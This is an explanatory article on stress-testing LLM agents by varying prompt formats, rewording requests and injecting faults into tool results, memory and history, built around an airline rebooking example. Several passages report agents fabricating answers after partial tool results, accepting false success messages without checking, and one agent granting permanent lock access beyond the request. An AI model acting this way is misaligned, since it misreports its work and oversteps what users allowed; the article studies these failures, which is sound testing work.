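With only the 26 sound airline tasks, ten formats would show a spread of about 24 points by chance. (If some tasks always succeed and others always fail, chance contributes less.)

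Ku's *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight reasoning models on law school admission questions under three different prompts. On 77 questions, one small model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1%, a statistically significant spread of 17 points. On 1,037 questions from other years, the same model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7% with the same prompts, a spread of 1.5 points.

Chance cannot explain the 76-point spread on LLaMA-2-13B, because with 1,000 questions per task it would produce a spread of at most 5 points across ten formats. It may explain some of the 7.5-point median spread. Sclar and colleagues also expected about 17% of tasks to gain at least 5 points of spread when the number of formats rose from ten to twenty, so the figures from ten formats and from 320 are not directly comparable.

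A tester can get a fair baseline by running the original format as many times as there are variants and comparing the spread of the two sets of results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also distinguishes rerunning one template, which tests repeatability, from changing it, which tests robustness. It recommends publishing the number of variants and the rule for combining their scores. The same noise can affect which prompt appears best, a problem that *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) addresses.

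### Rigid answer matching

The scoring rule can create sensitivity too. Sclar and colleagues scored models by ranking, which takes the valid option the model gives the highest probability, and by prefix matching, which checks whether the generated text begins with the expected answer. In one task, on stereotypes in short passages, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under ranking. Under prefix matching, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. The effect also reversed between scoring rules in a second task. An effect that reverses with the scoring rule is poor evidence of how well a model understood the passage.

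In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. They scored the replies first with the usual rigid methods and then with a second language model, which judged whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer.

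Gemma-2 showed the largest contrast, on a set of school science questions. Under rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The study also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible for twelve scores with so small a deviation. On the same benchmark, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models when the judge did the scoring. Two older models, from 2023, became similarly steady under the judge, so newer training does not explain the change.

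Matching software that recognises equivalent expressions can also keep rankings stable without a judge. On a mathematics benchmark that used such software, the rankings had a correlation of 0.96 whether the software or a judge scored the answers.

The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. The study's higher figure of 0.90 comes from adding three commercial models, which widens the range of ability and makes a stable ranking easier to get.

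For finding failures, it matters more that a stable average can hide unstable answers. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, the model's answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The models ran with random sampling switched off, so most of those changes probably came from the templates. But the templates varied wording and layout together, so the results don't show which of the two was responsible.

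The criticism also applies to some of the encoding results. Altıntaş and colleagues scored their models by the probability of each answer option, which Hua and colleagues consider a rigid method, so the drops for look-alikes and styled text may be too large. But some format failures are real. The models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) were instructed to put the final answer in a box labelled with the placeholder "ANSWER", and they sometimes copied the placeholder instead of answering, which no judge could mark as correct.

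Changing the prompt may make little measurable difference to stronger models' accuracy on questions of this kind. On the 1,037 law school questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% under Ku's three prompts, and these scores counted as equivalent within two points. However, they were so close to 100% that they had almost no room to vary.

### When the format is part of the task

If the airline assistant tells the customer "you're on the 21st now", a judge should accept that as equivalent to "21 May". But ordinary software has to read a tool call. If the booking tool expects `2024-05-21`, it may reject `21 May` and leave the customer on the old flight. A judge that scored the agent's intention would then pass a run in which the booking never changed. None of the six benchmarks used by Hua and colleagues involves tool calls, so their results do not show how much sensitivity remains when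 exact form matters.

The final database state, together with a record of rejected calls, is a better oracle here. An agent that reads the error message and resends the date in the right form has wasted one step, whereas an agent that gives up has failed the task. Software that forces every call into a fixed structure can prevent missing brackets and wrong field names, but a well-formed call can still contain the wrong date or a Cyrillic letter in the reservation number.

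The agent experiments by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that mild layout changes do little harm, and less than rewording does. However, the experiments changed the layout of the tool descriptions and results, not the customer's request. A more demanding test would put the unusual format or character in a value that the agent has to pass on, such as a date, flight number or reservation code, because an agent can understand an oddly formatted code and still copy it into a search that finds nothing.

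## Changing the wording and meaning of the request

Once a tester changes the words of a request and not just its format, the customer may no longer be asking for the same thing. Researchers use "semantic perturbation" and similar terms for rewording a request, for adding irrelevant material to it, and for changing what it asks for. Each needs its own metamorphic relation. In these examples the sick customer has an economy ticket:

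| Change | What the customer writes | What must hold at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | I'm ill. Please move my flight from 20 May to 21 May. | The reservation is on 21 May |
| Rewording | I've come down with something. Could I fly on 21 May instead of 20 May? | The same database as without the change |
| Irrelevant material | The original request, plus: My sister flew with you last week and loved it. | The same database, with no action on the sister's bookings |
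| Changed task | I'm ill. Please move my flight from 20 May to 22 May. | The reservation is on 22 May and nothing else differs |

An assistant that moves every flight by one day, whatever the customer writes, would fail only the last row.

Confusing a change in wording with a change in meaning can make correct behaviour look like a failure. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) tests models on security logs and compares random character edits with "semantic-level noise", which covers both paraphrase and subtly altered context. With 10% of the input perturbed, character edits lowered performance by less than 5%, and semantic noise lowered it much more. But if the paraphrasing software altered a fact in a log, a different answer may have been correct.

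### When a rewording changes the task

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can narrow a request. Suppose the customer will fly on whichever day that week is cheapest. "Change my flight" lets the assistant offer 19 May, while "postpone my flight" rules out that earlier date. The choice of verb matters even more when it determines whether the agent should act at all. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that asking Qwen3-8B to *write* a function often triggered a tool call, while asking it to *discuss* the function could produce a text reply. A person would also treat those as different requests, so a fuzzer that swapped the verbs and expected the same tool call would report a false failure.

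Whether two requests are equivalent can also depend on the database. If the tester shortens the sick customer's message to "Please move my flight to 21 May", the correct result stays the same for an economy ticket. But if the customer has an insured basic economy ticket that is more than 24 hours old, the assistant can cancel it only because of the illness. The shortened request omits that reason, so the assistant has to ask for it. Similarly, "rebook me for 21 May" could permit a cancellation and a new purchase, which "move my flight" does not clearly permit. The tester therefore has to work out the correct result for each version in every database state the test will use.

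In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) distinguished rewordings that preserve a request from those that add a constraint. They work for Unusual, a vendor in the industry that tracks how AI assistants mention brands. They asked OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search to recommend products, and measured the overlap between two recommendation lists as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

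Repeating the same request gave an overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Simple rewordings, such as "best CRM" to "top CRM" (a CRM is customer management software), lowered it to 0.288. Adding constraints such as "for a SaaS startup" lowered it to 0.135, but that further drop isn't evidence of a fault, because a startup may need a different product. The drop from reruns to simple rewordings is better evidence of a fault, although the reruns used a separate set of prompts. One of the simple rewordings also changed "recommend a CRM" to "compare top CRMs", which arguably asks for a longer list.

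Contradictory requests may have no single right result. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that agents could often work out what an ambiguous request meant from general knowledge, but did much worse when the instructions were logically incompatible. If a customer asks to keep the original flight and also to move it, the agent should ask which they want. A test that accepts only one final database state would fail the agent for asking, unless the simulated customer can answer.

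### AgentDiff

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) is a large comparison of rewording with changes of presentation. It tested ten models on questions from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents). Each model worked in two scaffolds, where a scaffold is the instructions and code that turn a model into an agent. In the chain-of-thought scaffold, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the ReAct scaffold, it alternates between reasoning, taking an action and reading the result.

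One model on one benchmark in one scaffold is a cell. The main design has 60 cells, and eight more use other models to write the paraphrases. Five operators produced the variants:

| Operator | What it does | Class | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the whole question | Meaning-bearing | 0.480 |
| Synonym | Replaces two or three common verbs or adjectives | Meaning-bearing | 0.257 |
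| Reorder | Moves sentences or clauses | Presentation | 0.284 |
| Format | Puts statements in bullets or on separate lines | Presentation | 0.078 |
| Distractor | Inserts an irrelevant sentence | Presentation | 0.485 |

All five operators are meant to leave the right answer unchanged. The label "meaning-bearing" describes the words an operator changes and does not imply that the task changes. The study reports 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 variants. One variant per operator would give at most 7,650, so either some operators produced several variants of the same question or the two totals count different things.

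The inconsistency rate for an operator *o* in a cell *c* is the share of its *N* questions on which the final answer differs from the answer to the original:

`IR(c, o) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [answer to variant i ≠ answer to original i]`

The bracket equals 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match, regardless of which answers are correct. An agent that corrects a wrong answer after a paraphrase therefore also counts as inconsistent. The gap for a cell is the average rate for the two meaning-bearing operators minus the average for the three presentation operators. For example, if paraphrases changed 30% of answers and synonyms 20%, while reordering changed 10%, formatting 4% and distractors 10%, the gap would be 25 − 8, or 17 percentage points.

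A paraphrase usually changes far more text than a line break does, which might explain the gap by itself. Zhang and Guo therefore matched variants by severity, measured as edit distance (the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other) scaled by length. Within each cell, they sorted the variants into ten bins by distance and took equal numbers from both classes in each bin. The average gap changed little, from 18.90 to 19.69 points, and was positive in 64 of 68 cells. Three other measures of severity gave gaps of 18.9 to 20.9 points. Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11.10 points across 48 cells.

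### How far to trust the 19.69 points

From those two averages, the gap in the 20 Qwen cells must have been about 40 points, nearly four times the gap elsewhere. In the main design, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote the meaning-bearing variants (paraphrases and synonyms), and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, one of the ten models under test, judged whether they kept the question's meaning. Fixed rules made the presentation changes and preserved every number and question word.

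Any change of meaning that the judge missed would therefore raise only the meaning-bearing side. If 10% of those rewrites changed the question and the agents answered the new one correctly, the gap could grow by up to 10 points. Zhang and Guo leave human checks of equivalence to future work. They compared paraphrases written by the small Qwen model with those written by a model from another family on eight cells, and the resulting gaps correlated only weakly (0.34). When a second judge re-examined a sample of decisions, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 cells.

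The study compared each variant with a single original run and never reran the unchanged questions, so some of the changed answers would have changed anyway. This affects the gap between the two classes less than it affects their individual rates. If reruns alone changed 15% of answers, both classes would include roughly that 15%, and the subtraction would remove most of it. But without reruns, nobody can tell how often a paraphrase itself changed an answer, or whether bullet points had any effect. Random variation is still a problem for newer agents. *The "I Don't Know" Filter* (2026) found that, on most benchmarks, the rate at which agents succeeded in every repeat of a function-calling task fell by about 10% by the fifth repeat.

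Seven of the ten models have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the result is limited evidence about the agents that companies use now. Zhang and Guo ran a check on new data with a larger Qwen model, which has 14 billion parameters. They had predicted a gap when a capable model faces a manageable task. The gap averaged 1.08 points in the four cells of that kind and 0.38 in the other two. The reported statistical significance comes from pooling these six cells with 28 earlier ones.

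The earlier 28 are hard to reconcile with the headline result. Only 14 had a positive gap, and their average is 4.7 points. Only four of the 68 main cells lack a positive gap, so the 28 cannot be a subset of the 68 unless the gap was calculated differently. An earlier version of the paper, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, is more cautious than *AgentDiff*. Its summary reports that the result loses significance under a stricter statistical test and retracts two earlier explanations of the gap.

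Zhang and Guo also compared the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning step by step. Its first action was as stable after a rewording as after a presentation change. From the second step on, rewording made its written reasoning less similar to the original run than a presentation change did, by 0.056 at step two and 0.093 at step three. The divergence also lasted 0.17 steps longer on average. They call this stealth divergence because a tester who watched only the first action would miss it.

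However, this model's answers hardly differed between the two classes, so most of the extra drift must have been harmless, since an agent can solve the same sum by another route. Among the original ten models, the longer divergence was clear only on school arithmetic. Drift could matter more in tasks that change records, which none of the three benchmarks includes. A model can discard a wrong equation, but an airline assistant may be unable to restore a reservation it cancelled along the way.

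### Irrelevant material

*AgentDiff* groups distractors with layout changes and draws the distractors from a fixed pool of plainly irrelevant sentences. Material that looks relevant can be harder to ignore. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems, using eight transformations that its summary describes as preserving meaning. One leaves the problem unchanged. Six others paraphrase it, reorder its facts, lengthen it, shorten it, set it in an academic context, or set it in a business context. The last adds a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception, which the study elsewhere calls "semantic-altering".

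The contrasts lowered every model's average score by 0.09 to 0.45. The score measures how closely the text of a solution resembles a reference solution, so a drop does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. Each version ran only once, with random sampling, and the limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off models that reason at length. Despite the title, the models answered questions without using tools.

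De Zarzà and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that larger models are less stable. The share of results that changed by less than 0.05 was lower for the larger Qwen model (69.7%, against 79.6% for the smaller one), but higher for the larger Hermes model (67.1% against 50.7%) and the larger gpt-oss model (64.5% against 27.0%).

When an agent uses a search tool, padding in the request can cause errors before the model reads any results. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) added chatter and unrelated context to questions about an email archive. With a search method that matches keywords, accuracy fell by 26.0 points because the right email dropped out of the top five results far more often. With a search method that learns which words matter, the best model lost only 3.0 points, and the search found the right email almost as often as before. A tester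 who saw only the final answers might have blamed the language model for a fault in the search.

### TAI3 and the boundaries of intent

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *INTENTEST*, designed a tester that starts from the tools an agent can call. They later presented it at the NeurIPS conference as *TAI3*. It combines a stated design with a guided search:

1. For each tool parameter, a language model divides the possible values into classes under three headings. With a valid value, the agent should carry out the request. It should reject an invalid one or give a warning, and if the value is missing or vague, it should ask.
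2. The model writes one seed request for each class.
3. It rewrites the seed to make it more confusing, and a language model discards any version that changes the user's intent.
4. A small model estimates how hard it is to recover the intent from each remaining version, and the tester runs the hardest ones on the agent.
5. If a rewriting strategy exposes an error, the tester saves it for later use on similar parameters.

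A bill-payment tool with five parameters produced 25 classes. For the payment date, 29 February in a leap year is valid, 30 February is invalid, and a request with no date is underspecified. Moving from one class to another changes the task, while the rewriting in step 3 is supposed to change only the wording. Both kinds of change can expose serious errors. When a user asked a smart-lock agent to give a guest weekly access, which the tool did not support, the agent granted permanent access.

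Feng and colleagues tested agents on 80 tool functions, from finance to smart homes. They counted the share of classes in which the tester found at least one error within five queries, and compared TAI3 with a simpler method that rewrites a request after reflecting on its last failed attempt:

| Class of request | Simpler method | TAI3 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 55.6% | 63.5% |
| Invalid | 56.7% | 62.4% |
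| Underspecified | 58.4% | 64.3% |

These figures are much higher than an agent's failure rate on a single request. An agent that failed at random on 15% of runs would fail at least once in five runs 55.6% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵), even with no rewording. None of the published comparisons repeats the unchanged seed requests to measure this effect. It affects the gain over the simpler method less, because both methods had the same five queries.

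The ranking in step 4 introduces a bias because it favours requests whose intent is hard to recover, and these are also the most likely to have lost the original intent. For example, one saved strategy replaces a clear choice of travel class with vague words that imply more comfort. If a request for business class becomes a request for "something a bit more comfortable", it is underspecified, and the agent should ask what the customer means. If the test still counts only a business-class booking as correct, the agent fails even though it acted correctly. The only safeguard against such failures is a check by a language model.

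### Agents that leave work undone

The best evidence that rewording affects actions comes from the other part of the study by Chen and colleagues. They had a model rewrite requests in ten styles, such as indirect, formal and concise, and used a rule-based program to imitate four varieties of English. Software checked that every number and name survived, and a second model checked the intent. Two of the researchers also labelled 120 variants by hand and always agreed on the intent. The agents ran three times on each version, including the unchanged request, and plain rewrites served as a control.

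For the newest model they tested, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, some of the changes in percentage points were:

| Version of the request | Questions about emails | ToolTalk (tool-using conversations) | WorkBench (email tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0 | +4.1 |

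Of the 42 comparisons, covering 14 styles and varieties on three benchmarks, 16 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. The losses from concise requests on ToolTalk are less certain. They were the only significant result among 12 control comparisons, and there would be about an 11% chance of at least one result that strong even if the rewrites had no effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because the instructions were already terse before they were shortened.

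On ToolTalk, the agents mostly failed by omitting required tool calls. Under indirect and formal requests, the share of required calls they made fell by 6.8 to 17.0 percentage points, depending on the style and the model, while wrong actions did not increase significantly. Some omissions after indirect requests may be reasonable caution. If a customer writes only "I'm ill and my flight is on the 20th", an assistant might sensibly ask before changing anything. Caution explains the omissions after formal requests less well, because those requests should still state plainly what the user wants.

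ToolTalk restores the correct history before each turn, so the losses leave out errors that would carry over and build up during a conversation. Gupta let the agents run each task through to the end. The Gemini agents succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with unchanged requests and in 141 of 160 with heavily altered ones. The alterations combined paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections (such as "22 May, sorry, 21 May"), and half of the runs in each group also had tool faults, so rewording alone may not account for the 14 extra failures.

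## Changing tool results, memory and history

Rewording a customer's request doesn't change the record that the airline's database returns for a given query. Real tools are less reliable, and sometimes time out, return incomplete records, or confirm changes they didn't make. An agent may also be working from an outdated note or a history full of its own failed attempts. A tester can create each of these conditions on purpose.

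### Tool results

The usual method is to put a thin layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer intercepts a call and decides what the agent receives back. For the sick customer, the main operators are:

| Operator | What the agent receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | "Service unavailable", or no reply within the time limit | Try again, use another tool, or tell the customer it cannot help yet |
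| Partial data | The reservation without its cabin field | Notice the gap and find out the cabin before changing anything |
| Wrong value | "Economy" for a basic economy ticket | Notice the conflict with other information, if it has any |
| False success | "Flight changed", though the reservation is still for 20 May | Read the reservation again before telling the customer |

The tester also has to decide how long a fault lasts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) defines nine fault types. Three of them (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) have a 50% chance of clearing at each retry. The other six, which include refused permissions and truncated results, never clear, so the agent has to find another route. Each of the paper's 30 tasks therefore has a second way to reach the answer.

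Faults that looked like ordinary data misled agents most. Across 2,100 runs with four models, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3% of cases. This rose to 38.3% when tools returned partial results. When the operating system refused permission, the rate was 15.3%, and in 78.1% of those runs the agent gave no answer or admitted that it had none. In one example, a file reader returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750.

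Kaynar and colleagues then varied only the content of the tool's reply, keeping the tool and the timing and persistence of the fault the same. Agents made up answers in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after a valid but empty one, and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. For the smallest model, the rates after a partial result and a refusal were similar (37% and 33%). An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication overall but did not help with partial results, presumably because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing.

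*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether models noticed a failure separately from whether they recovered from it. Six models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms.

Comparing final database states would have missed most of this. After receiving a wrong value, agents reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. Two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time, so the difference is within normal variation. If an agent reads a wrong fare and quotes it to the customer, the database doesn't change, so only checking the agent's replies would catch the mistake.

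Iannillo's *ChaosLLM* (2025) reports similar results from a smaller experiment, which tested three OpenAI models on five simple questions, such as how to split a restaurant bill, over 225 runs. The faults made a tool unreachable, slow or silent, or made it return a wrong value. Slightly wrong values led to a wrong final answer in 24 of 45 runs, and obviously garbled ones in seven. (The article's text gives 26 for the first figure, but its outcome counts add up to 24.) Slow tools had no effect within the 60-second limit.

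*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) uses faults in which the web server returns a success code with an empty or incomplete reply.

### Keeping the database consistent

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) separate what a tool reports from what it did. They describe a call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r the response, S the true state before the call and S′ the state after it. Most agent software assumes that r correctly describes the change from S to S′. A tester can break that link in either direction:

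| Tool's reply | Reservation afterwards | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21 May | Normal operation |
| Success | 20 May | Whether the agent checks before it informs the customer |
| Timeout | 21 May | Whether the agent checks before it tries again |
| Timeout | 20 May | Whether the agent tries again at all |

The second row is the false success operator, which *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies to this kind of airline booking. Suppose the sick customer has an economy ticket. The tester blocks the database update but lets the success message through. If the assistant reads the reservation again, it finds that the date is still 20 May and can repeat the change or tell the customer about the problem. If it does not, the customer turns up on 21 May with a ticket for the day before.

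The test works because every other reply still comes from the unchanged reservation. If the tester forgot to block the update, the success message would be true, and an assistant that skipped the check would do no harm. If the tester also faked the later lookup to show 21 May, even a careful assistant could not discover the problem and would fail the test unfairly. The passenger list and the number of free seats on 21 May must also match the unchanged reservation. Keeping every later reply consistent with that reservation is harder than editing one message, because it requires a working simulation of the environment.

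In the third row, the tool makes the change but its reply never arrives. Repeating a change of date may do no harm, whereas repeating a new booking buys a second ticket. Mansoor and colleagues describe three other mismatches that occur in real systems:

- **Delayed visibility:** the change succeeds, but a lookup straight afterwards still returns the old record.
- **Partial success:** a compound action takes effect only in part, possibly with no error message.
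- **Stale conflict:** someone else has changed the record since the agent last read it.

With delayed visibility, an assistant that checks the reservation will see 20 May and may reasonably try again. The tester has to decide beforehand whether retrying counts as a failure, and whether the tool should ignore a repeated request.

### Memory

Suppose the assistant saved a note in an earlier conversation that this customer has an economy ticket. The tester can change that note in three ways, each with its own expected result:

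- **Update it.** The tester changes both the reservation and the note to basic economy. The assistant should now refuse to move the flight.
- **Delete it.** The reservation stays economy. The assistant can look up the cabin, so the final database should be the same as with the note.
- **Contradict it.** The tester changes the reservation to basic economy and leaves the old note in place. The assistant should follow the reservation and refuse.

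Contradictions are the hardest case to handle because an outdated note can still match the request well, and *PACMI* (2026) notes that memory systems may therefore keep retrieving it. Editing the memory store tests both retrieval and the agent's use of what it retrieves, but the tester has to confirm that the note reached the context. Putting the note straight into the context tests only how the agent uses it.

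Outdated memory can be worse than none. *TEPA* (2026) simulated a world whose rules change without notice. After the rules reversed completely, agents that kept every memory scored 0.210, agents without memory scored 0.309, and agents that withdrew memories once new evidence contradicted them scored 0.950. Tasks that ran on real files gave almost the same figures. A memory test should therefore include runs without memory, because comparing two memory systems only with each other could hide that both do harm.

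*STALE*, by Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), contains 400 scenarios in which later evidence makes a stored fact obsolete. It tests whether the model detects the change, rejects a question that assumes the old fact, and acts on the new fact without a reminder. The best system got 55.2% right overall. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained one, so the wording of a request can affect whether a model relies on an outdated memory. For example, a customer who writes "as I have an economy ticket, please move my flight" makes the old note look more credible. A tester who changed only the memory or only the wording would miss this effect.

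### History

A tester can insert turns into the history, delete them or rewrite them. The best-controlled results come from Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, who tested agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They stopped a run partway through and continued it from the same state, with the same number of actions left, but with a different history. In some continuations they inserted failed turns, each with an invalid action and its error message. In others they inserted neutral turns of the same length, or deleted the most recent failures. The changes in success rate, in percentage points, were:

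| Change to the history | Branch at 25% of the run | Branch at 50% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One failed turn inserted | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| One neutral turn inserted | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Three failed turns inserted | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| Three neutral turns inserted | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| One failed turn deleted | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Two failed turns deleted | +20.0 | +13.6 |

The neutral turns show that extra text alone accounts for about two-thirds of the loss with three turns. Across all settings, failed turns lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral ones. The large gains from deleting two failures are harder to interpret, because only runs with at least two failures qualified and deletion also shortens the history.

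Editing a conversation with a customer can also leave the customer's later replies out of place. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) edits one of the assistant's earlier turns at a time and then replays the user's recorded messages. If the edit removes a question about insurance, the customer's "yes" no longer has a question to answer, and the test itself is partly responsible for any confusion that follows. A simulated customer could respond to the edited turn instead, but that would also change the customer's wording.

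Deleting a turn also does not undo what the agent did in it. If the agent cancelled the reservation and the tester removes that exchange, the reservation is still cancelled. The tester has to take the expected result from the database, not from the edited conversation.

### What a changed request cannot reach

Testers who favour these operators often argue that prompt fuzzing cannot replace them. Iannillo, for example, writes that prompt-level tests leave failures in tools and memory untested. For tool results, the argument has three premises:

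1. Some failures occur only after the agent has acted and received a particular observation in reply.
2. Changing only the request leaves the environment's replies as they were. The same action in the same state gets the same reply.
3. In the unchanged environment, no sequence of actions produces that observation.

Therefore, no variant of the request can produce those failures, and they lie outside the prompt fuzzer's perturbation space. This conclusion depends on the third premise, which is easy to leave out. Suppose E(s, a) is the environment's reply to action a in state s. A new wording can change which actions the agent takes, and through them the state, but it cannot change E. A prompt fuzzer can therefore produce only the observations that E gives for some sequence of actions from the starting state. If the airline's booking tool works properly, those observations do not include a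 false success.

A model reads a single sequence of tokens, so a tester who controls the whole sequence can insert a fabricated tool result, such as a false success message, and see what the agent does next. This is still a context perturbation by definition, because the tester is writing outside the request.

Moving a message from a tool result to the customer's request makes it a different test. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave 13 open models advice about a failed call. They put the advice either at the end of the tool result or in a new user turn, and either kept the failed call in the history or removed it. These choices changed what the models did next even when the advice was the same. In Llama models, for instance, removing the failed call led to a severe "stopping failure", which did not occur when the call stayed in the history and the advice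 came in a new user turn. Some conditions differ in more than one way, so the results do not isolate the effect of labelling a text as coming from the user or from a tool.

Timing and state matter more in the airline case, where the request arrives before the assistant has called any tool. A pasted success message would answer a call that never happened. When the assistant did call the booking tool, the call would succeed and move the flight to 21 May. Fabricated text can replace a tool result for one step, but the next call goes to the real environment.

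Still, the objection exposes a limit of the argument. A customer could falsely claim that a colleague has already moved the flight and ask the assistant to confirm it. An assistant that confirmed this without checking would show much the same weakness as one that trusted a false success message. If the tester counts both as one failure mode, prompt fuzzing may find it through the customer's message. The three premises establish that prompt fuzzing can't reach some test cases, but it would take experiments to learn whether those cases contain new failure modes.

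The other objection is that a reworded request can steer the agent into a faulty tool. Wording does affect what an agent reads: in the email experiments by Chen and colleagues, padding in the request pushed the right message out of the search results. Whether an agent encounters a fault also depends on which tools it calls. Two of Kraishan's faults affected one particular tool and took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials, because the agents did not always call it. In *ChaosLLM*, agents answered correctly after a tool had stopped responding only in runs where they never called that tool.

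A request can influence what the agent observes, but only by selecting among replies that the environment can already give. If an airline's real system fails for bookings with an infant, a request that mentions a baby may well find the bug. A test environment where every tool works has no such bug. Prompt fuzzing can therefore discover more on a live system with unknown faults than in most benchmarks. It also combines well with fault injection, because a tester can inject a fault into one tool and vary the wording to see which requests lead the agent to it.

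### AgentNoiseBench

*AgentNoiseBench* compares changes to the request with changes to tool results on a large scale. Its taxonomy comes from records of real conversations between users and agents, and has five kinds of noise on each side:

| User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Execution failures |
| Inconsistent instructions | Incomplete responses |
| Redundant information | Redundant information |
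| Topic drift | Erroneous outputs |
| Boundary probing (testing the limits of what the agent knows) | Misleading signals |

A language model writes the noise, following instructions that the benchmark's designers tuned to do as much damage as possible while the task stays solvable:

`θ* = arg max L(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1`

Here x is a user message or a tool result, G is the model that rewrites it, and θ is the set of instructions given to G. L measures how much worse a strong reference agent, A_ref, such as o3, performs with the noise. After tuning the instructions, the designers used the same ones for every model under test.

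The solvability constraint matters because testers learn nothing about an agent from its failure on an impossible task, but it is hard to guarantee. In one published example, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation includes. The true record shows an economy ticket with one bag, but the altered tool result shows a first-class ticket with three. The agent can still give the right answer only if a second call or another tool returns the true record.

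The benchmark covers 24 models by its own count, some with reasoning both on and off, and its results table has 25 rows. Each model attempted each task four times. The success rates on τ²-Bench and on VitaBench, which includes delivery and in-store services, were:

| | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| τ²-Bench, average of all rows | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
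| VitaBench, GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| VitaBench, average of all rows | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

*AgentNoiseBench* concludes that models are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. On τ²-Bench, tool noise hurt performance more in all 25 rows. On VitaBench, tool noise hurt more in 14 rows, user noise hurt more in five, and six were tied.

The problem with this conclusion is that the tuning makes each kind of noise as strong as it can but doesn't make the two equally strong. An execution failure removes the whole tool result, while redundant information only adds to a request. On τ²-Bench, user noise lowered o3's own score by only 2 points, compared with 13 for tool noise. o3 may cope well with unclear requests, or the tuning may never have found strong user noise. A simulated customer can also clear up an ambiguity when the agent asks about it, which would weaken the noise during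 the run.

Redundant information is the only type of noise added to both user requests and tool results, so it allows a closer comparison of the two. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 73.2% without noise, 64.8% with redundant requests and 66.7% with redundant tool results. Most other models also showed a small difference between the two redundant conditions. GPT-5.2 fell to 34.8% with execution failures, which have no counterpart among the request changes. Much of the gap between request noise and tool noise may therefore reflect which faults the designers included in each.

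The detailed airline results probably contain an error, so they cannot be used to answer the question. For 15 of the 16 models listed, the score with ambiguous requests is identical to the score with misleading tool results. The scores for the two kinds of redundancy also match for 15 of the 16. Independent experiments would be unlikely to produce so many exact matches.

A fairer comparison would apply each kind of noise at several strengths and match the kinds by a count, such as the number of missing facts that the task requires. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by testing missing, redundant and incorrect information in each of four parts of the context. These are the request, the written procedures, the carried-over history and memory, and the tool contract, which covers tool names, arguments and returned fields.

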